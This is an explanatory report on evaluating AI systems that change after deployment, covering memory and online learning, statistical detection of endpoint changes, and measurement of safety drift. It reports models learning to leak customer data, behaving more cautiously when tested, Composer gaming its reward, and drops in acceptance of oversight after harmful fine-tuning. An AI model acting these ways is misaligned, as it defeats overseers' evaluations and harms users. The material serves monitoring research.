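Lin and colleagues add two useful comparisons. One is an agent that works through the same tasks without saving anything, which shows how much scores vary without learning. The other is the experienced agent tested with its memory switched off. If its score returns to the old level, the memory caused the change.

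Their results show why the agent without memory is needed for comparison. Between two of the checks, its score fell in 23.6% of cases, although it had nothing to forget. The score of an agent using a method called SkillBoost fell in 21.3% of cases, so that rate is not evidence of forgetting. Another method, SkillOpt, also led to declines slightly less often than the agent without memory, but some of its declines were much larger. In the worst tenth of cases, the average loss was 12.7 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.5 for the agent without memory. That tenth accounted for about 87% of SkillOpt's total loss, so a tester who followed only a few histories could easily have missed most of the loss.

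An average can even improve while some histories become unsafe. Suppose the insurer starts ten copies of its assistant, and each protects customers' details in 95 of 100 attempts to extract them. The copies then serve different customers for six months. Nine of them improve and now protect the details in 99 attempts. The tenth has served several customers who asked about a relative's claim, has noted that sharing such details pleases people, and protects them in only 70 attempts. The new average is

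(9 × 99 + 70) / 10 = 96.1.

The average has risen from 95 to 96.1, but one assistant now reveals a customer's details in 30 of 100 attempts. If each branch office has its own assistant with its own memory, about one office in ten may have this problem. If all the offices share one memory, there is a one in ten chance that every office has it.

If one history in ten turns bad, an evaluator who follows only one history has a 90% chance of following a good one, and asking more questions does not change that. The chance of seeing at least one bad history among *n* is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is only 65% for ten histories and reaches 95% at 29. The worst of 29 scores will look poor partly by chance, so the evaluator should compare it with the worst score among 29 agents that learned nothing.

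Testing should also continue after a repair. The insurer might delete the note about relatives, but the assistant may already have used it to write a general rule or a skill. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on whether repairs reach rules and skills derived this way, or whether repairs last once the agent starts learning again. An evaluator can check both by letting the repaired assistant resume work and then testing further copies of it.

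### Products that learn from users in their weights

Chat products commonly store notes about users, but updating weights from live use is rare. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January 2026, explains that developers freeze frontier models' weights on release. Claude's memory of past chats, for example, sits in a separate database. A main obstacle to updating weights from live use is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* said that the leading laboratories were still throwing away data their models could learn from. It also raised the possibility that laboratories will never need weight updates if a model can eventually read months of past work in a single prompt. Such a model would still change through use, but its history would be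 text that evaluators could copy.

The clearest exceptions come from the code editor Cursor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and zero for staying silent. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

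0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when there is at least a 25% chance that the user will accept it. The training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor must release each version before it can train the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a larger model that writes and edits code as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that a new version could reach users as often as every five hours. For each version, Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust the weights, and releases the new version only if it does well on a set of tests.

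SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the app kept many of its features but does not mention this training, so it is unclear whether Tab and Composer still learn this way. Other companies sell tools for this kind of training. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns customers' live data into training material and tests each update before release, but its press release does not name any product that uses the service. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, routinely updating a model's weights is still harder than adding memory, because teams must first be able to test for regressions, audit changes and undo them.

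### Can a test before release still count?

Tests before release would lose much of their value if models commonly updated their weights through use, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Today's frozen models keep the weights that evaluators tested, but a model that learned from every interaction would have different, untested weights after a month.

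The essay describes how a coding assistant could become less safe through ordinary use, without an attack. Suppose many users object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying users, it gradually learns to give in when they object. Another assistant might learn to recognize when it is being tested and behave more cautiously then. Constant testing could make this worse if the assistant also learns from the tests.

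The essay adds that no barrier separates the weights that hold safety training from the rest, so new learning can erode that training. Shao and colleagues found some evidence of this in models that set and solved their own coding problems, whose safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. The decline did not require explicitly harmful training data. Further safety training raised one such model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

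One proposed remedy is a drift bound, a limit on how much a model may change from the version evaluators tested. Crossing the limit would trigger a new evaluation. Choosing what to measure is difficult, since a small change in the weights could affect refusals more than a large one. A bound on behaviour would have to be defined for a specific behaviour, such as refusing requests for malicious code.

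Another proposal is to keep the safety behaviour in stable parts of the model while other parts learn. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes an early version of this design, a Google prototype called Hope, in which some parts change quickly while the deep layers stay mostly fixed. Google tested Hope's language skills and recall, but those tests don't show whether it would keep refusing harmful requests. The memory experiments give reason to doubt that stable parts would be enough. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the agents carried out more harmful requests even though all their weights were fixed and only their notes could change.

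Those experiments also weaken the essay's distinction between memory and learning in the weights. Notes that look harmless can make an agent less safe, and nobody would think to delete them. This undercuts the essay's reason for treating memory as the easier problem, which is that someone can delete a harmful document. Agents with memory therefore already face much of the problem that the essay predicts for continual learning, which it describes as still far off for frontier models.

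The main reply to the Oxford argument is that a provider can learn from users without changing the model's weights during every conversation. It can collect reactions, train a new version separately, test it and release it, as Cursor did with Composer. Each version is a fixed model that evaluators can save and test, and the provider can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong.

The model that users receive can therefore be tested, but the tests must still be good enough. Composer learned to avoid penalties for bad edits by asking users clarifying questions instead of editing. Jackson and colleagues say they noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and then changed the reward. With a new version every five hours, outside evaluators would also have little time to examine one before the next replaced it.

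Batches can also hide a slow decline if the provider compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and each update lowers that rate by half a percentage point, too little for a quick test to notice. After 30 updates, the model refuses 80%. At one update every five hours, that takes less than a week. The provider could catch the decline by also comparing each new version with the one that evaluators originally approved.

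## Detecting from outside that a model has changed

Outsiders can usually reach a model only through an endpoint, the address to which software sends requests for one model at one provider. To check whether the provider has changed the model, they can send it questions and compare the answers with those they saved earlier.

Two single answers can differ by chance, so the useful question is whether the answers from the two dates come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the auditing of language-model endpoints in this way. Write P(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the endpoint gives answer *y* to prompt *x* on the first date, and Q(*y*|*x*) for the same probability on the second. The tester chooses some prompts, collects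 answers on both dates, and decides between two hypotheses:

- H₀: P = Q for all the chosen prompts.
- H₁: P ≠ Q for at least one of them.

The tester sets a limit on the false alarm rate, often 5%, and wants high power, which is the probability of detecting a real change. Power depends on how large the change is, how many answers the tester collects, and which features of the answers the test compares.

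### The permutation test

Most methods in this section rely on a permutation test. Suppose the insurer asks its assistant the same yes-or-no question ten times in January and ten times in December. The assistant answers "yes" nine times in January and three in December.

1. Compute the difference between the two dates. Here the share of "yes" answers differs by 0.6.
2. Put all 20 answers in one pile and ignore their dates. The pile contains 12 "yes" and 8 "no".
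3. Shuffle the pile, deal it into two groups of ten, and compute the difference between the groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the assistant has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real split should look like any shuffled one. In this example, only about 2% of all possible splits give a difference of 0.6 or more in either direction, which is below 5% and so counts as a detected change. The same steps work for any measure of difference, and the tester doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution.

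The test assumes that answers from an unchanged system are interchangeable between dates, which is only roughly true of real endpoints. Servers process requests in batches, and both the other requests in a batch and the type of chip can slightly alter the model's calculations. Answers may therefore differ between a busy Monday and a quiet Sunday without any update. A null test spread over several days shows how large these differences are.

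### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compared the text of answers directly. They gave models short extracts from Wikipedia, 25 in each test, and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. For any two continuations of the same extract, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between two sets of answers is then

(average matches within set 1) + (average matches within set 2) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).

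If the model hasn't changed, a January answer resembles a December answer about as much as it resembles another January answer, so the distance between the two months' answers is close to zero. Statisticians call this type of measure the maximum mean discrepancy. With enough data, counting only identical answers would detect any difference, but a small sample of long answers may contain no identical pairs. Counting the positions where two answers match needs far less data, though it can miss some differences.

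The test had a median power of 77.4%, with ten answers per prompt on each side, against models that had been compressed or given a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, from 32 to 16 bits per weight. Gao and colleagues also trained a Llama model further on computer code and found that the Wikipedia test could detect the change. Training for one purpose evidently affects answers on unrelated subjects, so a tester doesn't need to guess what the provider was trying to change.

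In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves and needed no earlier record from each endpoint. Eleven endpoints gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the reference answers. The answers from one of them, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, were about as far from the reference as those of a different company's model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

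### Reading the model's probabilities

Each token in an answer is one draw from probabilities the model computed. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the endpoints that could be reached on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned them.

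Their method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. After repeating this on two dates, it averages the log probability of each token and computes

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens in the returned lists, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* on the first and second dates. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the lowest value in that list stands in for it. A permutation test then gives the p-value for *S*.

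One token is enough for two reasons. Further training and compression usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, so they shift its probabilities even for a meaningless prompt. A token's probability also contains much more information than a single sampled token. If an update raises a token's probability from 30% to 31%, its log probability rises from −1.204 to −1.171. A few requests can reveal this rise if the log probability normally fluctuates by less than that. A tester who saw only the sampled tokens would need about 33,000 answers on each date to detect the same rise with 80% power.

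Providers can easily obstruct the method. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. A provider could also recognise the "x" requests and keep answering them in the old way. The method also misses changes that do not affect the first token, such as a setting that makes the model end its answers sooner.

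### Inputs where two tokens tie

A later method from the same group, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), needs only the text of the reply (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

The method exploits temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The model first gives every token a score. If the two leading tokens differ in score by *g*, and the others are far behind, then at temperature *T* the model picks the leader with probability

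*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

At an exact tie, *g* is zero and *p* is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small update gives one token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model then picks that token 50.25% of the time, a change nobody would notice. At 0.01 it picks the token 73% of the time, and at 0.001 more than 99.99% of the time.

The general rule follows from the same formula. A small change δ in the gap moves *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ/*T*, while the variance of a single draw is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the square of the movement by the variance gives the strength of the signal in each answer:

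*p*(1 − *p*)δ²/*T*².

At a tie this equals δ²/(4*T*²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls to zero. Without a tie, the model becomes almost certain of its answer at low temperature. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) then shrinks faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the signal disappears. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary and for almost any small change in the weights.

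Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and noise on the servers obscures small differences between them. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 providers. With 2,000 prompts, they found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints, and on 78% when they included models that had to write out reasoning first.

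The tester records 50 answers to each border input as a baseline, and later checks need only a few. But an unchanged tie gives the same token three times in a row in a quarter of cases, which looks like a broken tie. Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts with three answers each, and the chance that five unchanged ties all do this is only about one in 1,000.

### Fingerprints of 800 answers

Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after each change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that uses the same prompts for every endpoint. One fingerprint consists of 800 answers of a few tokens each. Software converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together. For each prompt, the monitor computes the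 energy distance between the old and new answers:

2 × (average distance between old and new) − (average distance among the old) − (average distance among the new).

It adds these up over all prompts and runs a permutation test on the total. The monitor takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with a baseline. Once the evidence is strong enough, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

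Leshin and colleagues tested five changes on their own server. They replaced the model with one from another family, upgraded its version, switched the serving software, compressed the weights to 8 bits, and lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The first fingerprint after each change was enough to detect it, except for the lower temperature, which took 18 fingerprints. Most of these changes are large, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the monitor would detect a brief round of further training.

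### Access, cost and sensitivity

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare how well methods detect small changes. It turns one model into 58 altered versions by training it further for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five models with publicly available weights, which produced 290 versions.

The benchmark scores each method by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the method measures a larger difference between the original model and an altered version than between the original and itself. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

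| Method | What the endpoint must return | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | Short text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Longer text | 0.670 | $146 |
| B3IT | One token of text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Stability Monitor | Short text | Not tested | Not published |

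The B3IT result comes from a later, extended version of TinyChange with nine models, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. All costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

Model Equality Testing does worse here than its power of 77.4% would suggest because TinyChange includes much smaller changes than compression or watermarks. Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions could be chance, since their margins of error overlap, but the difference in cost is far too large to be chance.

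The $0.14 cost of log-probability tracking can mislead because, judging by the token counts that Chauvin and colleagues give, it covers only one request per hour. Each comparison in TinyChange used ten answers per prompt on each side, and ten new requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. Calculated the same way, the algebra questions would cost about $3,300 and Model Equality Testing about $1,500. The $2.20 for B3IT already covers all 15 requests in a check, so it costs nearly as little as log-probability tracking, and it works on many more endpoints.

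The models in TinyChange had at most 9 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models, and Chauvin and colleagues had to simulate the noise of a busy server. Their field results are therefore an important check that the methods work on live endpoints.

Detecting that a reseller has substituted a different model is easier. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Their audit uses 250 requests, costs between $0.003 and $0.048, and had high detection rates across 16 models, including gpt-6-luna and claude-sonnet-5.5. It compares the reseller's endpoint with the developer's own, so it can't detect a change that the developer makes to both.

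### Changes found on live endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent their one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't keep hosted copies stable, because the hosting company still chooses the precision, software and hardware. But open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so these counts don't show that they change much more often than others. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

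These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When the researchers asked about some of them, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The researchers also used a much stricter rule than in TinyChange. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it makes the method much less sensitive, so the true number of changes may be considerably higher than 37.

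In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints. Separately, they monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match one of these to a public notice. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The monitor detected the switch without using the notice.

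Stability Monitor recorded large differences in stability between hosts of the same model. In November 2025, nearly every new fingerprint of Kimi K2 at DeepInfra registered as a change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. In December it detected a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

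### False alarms from repeated testing

A false-alarm limit of 5% applies to one test. An hourly monitor runs 24 × 365 = 8,760 tests a year, so an endpoint that never changes will still produce about

8,760 × 0.05 = 438

false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on the first day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in a monitor for AI judges, the language models that companies use to score other models' answers. The judge repeatedly rescored a fixed set of examples that people had already labelled, and a standard test at the 5% level checked its recent scores each time. Although nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another, with only about 240 rescorings per run.

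A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of about 0.0000057 for each hourly test. A permutation test would then need at least 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, and a modest change might never reach that limit. This approach also tests each hour separately, so a slight difference that recurs for a week counts no more than one that appears once.

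### Cumulative-sum charts

Manufacturers have long had the same problem when they watch a machine for wear. The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart. Let *z*ₙ be the latest measurement, expressed in standard deviations above its normal average. The chart follows the sum

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *C*ₙ reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards zero while the process is normal. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best *k* is half the size of the shift one wants to detect. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5. A normal measurement then lowers the sum by 0.5 on average until it reaches zero, whereas a measurement after the shift raises it by 0.5. With *h* set to 5, the alarm comes after about ten shifted measurements, none of which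 needs to look unusual alone.

Users of these charts describe false alarms by the average run length, which is the average number of measurements before a false alarm when nothing has changed. An hourly test at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 measurements, or one false alarm every 20 hours. Reducing that to one false alarm a year requires an average run length of 8,760. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes.

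To choose the right threshold, the tester must know how the measurements vary when nothing has changed, but a new endpoint has no history to learn this from. Li calibrated a close relative of the CUSUM chart on 60 unchanged runs. This method raised few false alarms, but when Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, it detected the change in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

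### Sequential tests with e-values

Li's preferred method detected the same change in 97% and 83% of runs, with false alarms in about 3%. It uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 if nothing has changed. They let a tester check the results as often as desired.

Testing with e-values works like betting against the claim that the endpoint is unchanged. The tester starts with $1 and stakes everything on each new result, at odds that are fair or worse if the claim is true. Multiplying the e-values gives the tester's current wealth. By Ville's inequality, if the endpoint is unchanged, the probability that the tester ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check every hour, stop as soon as the wealth reaches $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the testing lasts.

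One formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is *e* = 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, so two such results in a row multiply to 25 and trigger an alarm. A p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71, so unremarkable results reduce the wealth.

This reduction causes a difficulty. After a quiet month the wealth is close to zero, and evidence of a real change must first make up the loss. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by combining e-values with the CUSUM chart. The wealth *M*ₙ restarts from 1 whenever it has fallen below that:

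*M*ₙ = *e*ₙ × max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1).

Because of the restarts, a false alarm will eventually occur. But if the tester waits for *M*ₙ to reach a threshold *A*, the average run length is at least *A*, and the tester can choose *A* without any history. With a threshold of 8,760, an hourly monitor averages at most about one false alarm a year, compared with 438. If a real change then produces a p-value of 0.01 every hour, the wealth grows fivefold each hour and passes the threshold in the sixth.

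The guarantee requires each new e-value to average at most 1 given everything the tester has already seen, a condition that *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) states for a similar monitoring task. A monitor that compares every new sample with one fixed baseline can violate this condition. If the baseline is unrepresentative, every later comparison will slightly suggest a change, and these errors will accumulate as if they were evidence. Stability Monitor combines e-values with a fixed baseline, so its actual false alarm rate may be higher than its threshold implies. A larger baseline, collected over several days, reduces the risk.

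### Limits of detection

All these methods need reference answers from before the change. A tester can generate them at any time from an open-weight model's published weights, but for a closed model someone must have collected them in advance. If the insurer kept only its January pass mark, it cannot use any of these tests in December to check whether the system has changed. If it kept the full answers, it can repeat the same prompts and compare the results, though it may have too few answers per prompt to detect a change reliably.

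A detected change may also be unimportant. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, and the change at Parasail was the replacement of broken hardware. Finding out how much a model's behaviour has changed, and whether users would care, requires a separate measurement.

Detecting a change does not identify its cause. Miao and colleagues explain that such a test cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or other changes in the serving software. In their experiments, even minor changes to the settings could make an unchanged model fail. The result also depends heavily on what the tester compares. *AgentProv* (2026) describes three tests of the same nine endpoints against reference copies of the models. Model Equality Testing accepted one endpoint as matching its reference, a test based on the ranking of answers accepted two, and a test based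 only on the model's choice of tools accepted seven. Five of the endpoints appeared to add a hidden system prompt, which can alter the wording of answers without altering the choice of tools. The tool-choice test may be more relevant to someone evaluating agents, while a researcher studying writing style would have reason to reject most of the nine endpoints.

When a test finds no change, that result applies only to the prompts it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this point about endpoints that pass Model Equality Testing. If the insurer's provider loosens a filter on personal data, sending the letter "x" will not reveal the change, because that prompt never triggers the filter. To detect it, the insurer would have to send its probes through the complete assistant and include prompts that contain customers' details.

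The change may also affect only some users. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 tended to affect the same users repeatedly, so a monitor using a single account could have reached unaffected servers every time.

A dishonest provider can evade detection by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the original model. *KBF* (2026) also cites work in which researchers trained a cheaper model to imitate the fingerprint of another. Testers can make evasion harder by changing their prompts, making them resemble ordinary requests and spreading them over several accounts. But each new prompt needs a baseline, so testers have to collect the original model's answers to spare prompts before any change occurs.

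## Measuring how much behaviour has changed

A monitor may show in December that the answers from the insurer's assistant no longer match January's. This alone doesn't show a change in safety or quality, because the new answers could be worse, better or just worded differently. For example, Gao and colleagues' test usually detected compression, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) found that storing a small Qwen model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 changed the quality of its answers by less than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. At 3 bits, quality fell by 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese text and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so the same compression could be tolerable for one customer and serious for another.

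The insurer therefore has to choose a property it cares about, such as whether the system refuses to reveal other customers' details. It then has to score the system on that property on both dates and work out whether chance could explain the difference.

### New failures and new successes

Suppose the assistant handles 80 of 100 test requests correctly in January. In December it fails ten of those 80 but succeeds at ten of the 20 it failed before. Its accuracy is 80% on both dates, so the net change is zero. The gross change, the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions, is 20%. If the ten new failures all concern flood claims, customers with flooded homes now get worse service even though overall accuracy is the same.

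In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) compared five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023. They used four prompts to have each model label online comments and discussions as toxic or not, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised accuracy, 87.9% still made at least one previously correct label wrong. Most of these errors are unlikely to be due to chance, because in 63.8% of them the model had given the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

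The new errors were also concentrated in toxic discussions. These made up 42.5% of a set of discussions from the software site GitHub but accounted for 90% of the new errors, so a moderator who relied on the updated model would have missed more abuse.

The measured change also depended on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, accuracy on one dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two examples. Two testers who each used only one of these prompts would have disagreed about whether accuracy had improved. These models are now old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones.

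A large gross change does not prove that a model has got worse either. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran an unchanged Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions and found that 1.3% of the outcomes flipped. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. One compressed version flipped 8.7% of outcomes with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 percentage points.

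Kübler and colleagues tell such cases apart with a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every question whose outcome stayed the same. If the model has not become worse, each flip is equally likely to be a new failure or a new success, so 20 flips would give ten of each on average. With 15 new failures and five new successes, the gross change is still 20%, but chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about 2% of the time.

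### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of requests for other people's details, and the insurer wants to know if that rate falls to 87%. If it asks different questions on each date, the number of independent answers it needs per date is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With these rates,

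*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770.

With only 100 answers per date, the insurer could reliably detect only a much larger fall, to about 75%.

Asking the same questions on both dates can reduce the number, because a question that is easy in January is usually easy in December, and the difficulty then drops out of the comparison. Kübler and colleagues show that the variance of the measured difference is then roughly the gross change divided by the number of questions. The insurer therefore needs about

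*n* ≈ 7.85 × (gross change) / (net change)².

If 5% of the questions become new failures and 2% become new successes, the gross change is 7% and the net change is 3 points. About 610 questions are enough to detect that net change. If the gross change is 20% and the net change is still 3 points, about 1,740 are needed, and pairing saves almost no questions.

### A calibrated instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adapts the compression study's method to safety. Its instrument measures a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or accepts being stopped by its operator.

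The comparison begins with 30 questions about accepting human oversight and 30 about self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down access or resources that its task doesn't require. Each question comes in six wordings. A third set has 35 harmful requests, each in one wording. Both versions of the model receive the same wordings, and a separate language model judges whether each reply is aligned.

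Six wordings of one question provide less evidence than six separate questions, because a model that fails one wording tends to fail the others. Kaplan therefore bases the margins of error on whole questions. In one comparison, the similarity between wordings tripled the variance, so 180 replies provided as much information as 60 unrelated ones.

In the null test, every version answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 versions and settings tested, the number expected by chance.

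A null test cannot show that the instrument would detect a real change, since a judge that labelled every reply "aligned" would also pass. Kaplan therefore also creates changes of known strength by training a model further on 6,000 medical questions, a chosen share of which have subtly harmful answers. Kaplan compares this model with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions, because any further training can change a model. Training on correct advice alone, for instance, made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests.

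To find the source of the noise, Kaplan had the judge label 600 replies a second time, and 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. In the self-interest comparisons, inconsistent judging accounted for 2–16% of the variability, and randomness in the tested models' replies accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than making the judge more consistent. The labels could still be wrong, because a judge that always makes the same mistake adds no noise.

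With 30 questions, the instrument could reliably detect a change of about 3 points on self-interest in a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer. For models with more varied answers, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

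### Harmful training with reasoning on and off

Kaplan tested two models with publicly available weights. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no separate reasoning phase. The table shows how many percentage points lower the share of aligned self-interest answers was than for the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
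|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights became steadily less aligned as the harmful share grew. Medical advice followed the same pattern. The copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

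For small differences, Kaplan reports a bound on how large a change could have gone unnoticed, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. At 25% harmful with reasoning off, the interval ran from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3. The interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with a fall of 9 points, so reporting "no change" would be misleading. At 75% harmful with reasoning on, the bound was 2.9 points, but this doesn't account for differences of up to about 3 points between the servers Kaplan used.

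A little reasoning hid most of the change. For the 75% copy, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler used instead of reasoning, such as rows of dots, seemed to hide some of the change too, but the evidence is weaker. Kaplan found little sign that the model planned something harmful and then gave a respectable answer, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of replies. Reasoning may hide the change because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Nobody has yet tested this by adding reasoning to the examples.

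The result with reasoning on is correct for people who use the model that way. But it can stop being true when someone shortens the reasoning to save time or money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

Combining many behaviours in one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared copies of Qwen trained only on correct advice with copies trained only on harmful advice, across seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Because this run had guided the choice of what to measure, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments.

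Kaplan's experiments covered two small models and deliberately induced changes. They included no closed model or real provider update, and most training mixtures had only one run. An outsider examining a provider's update would also lack the most useful comparison, a copy trained the same way but without the suspect material.

### Readings from inside the model

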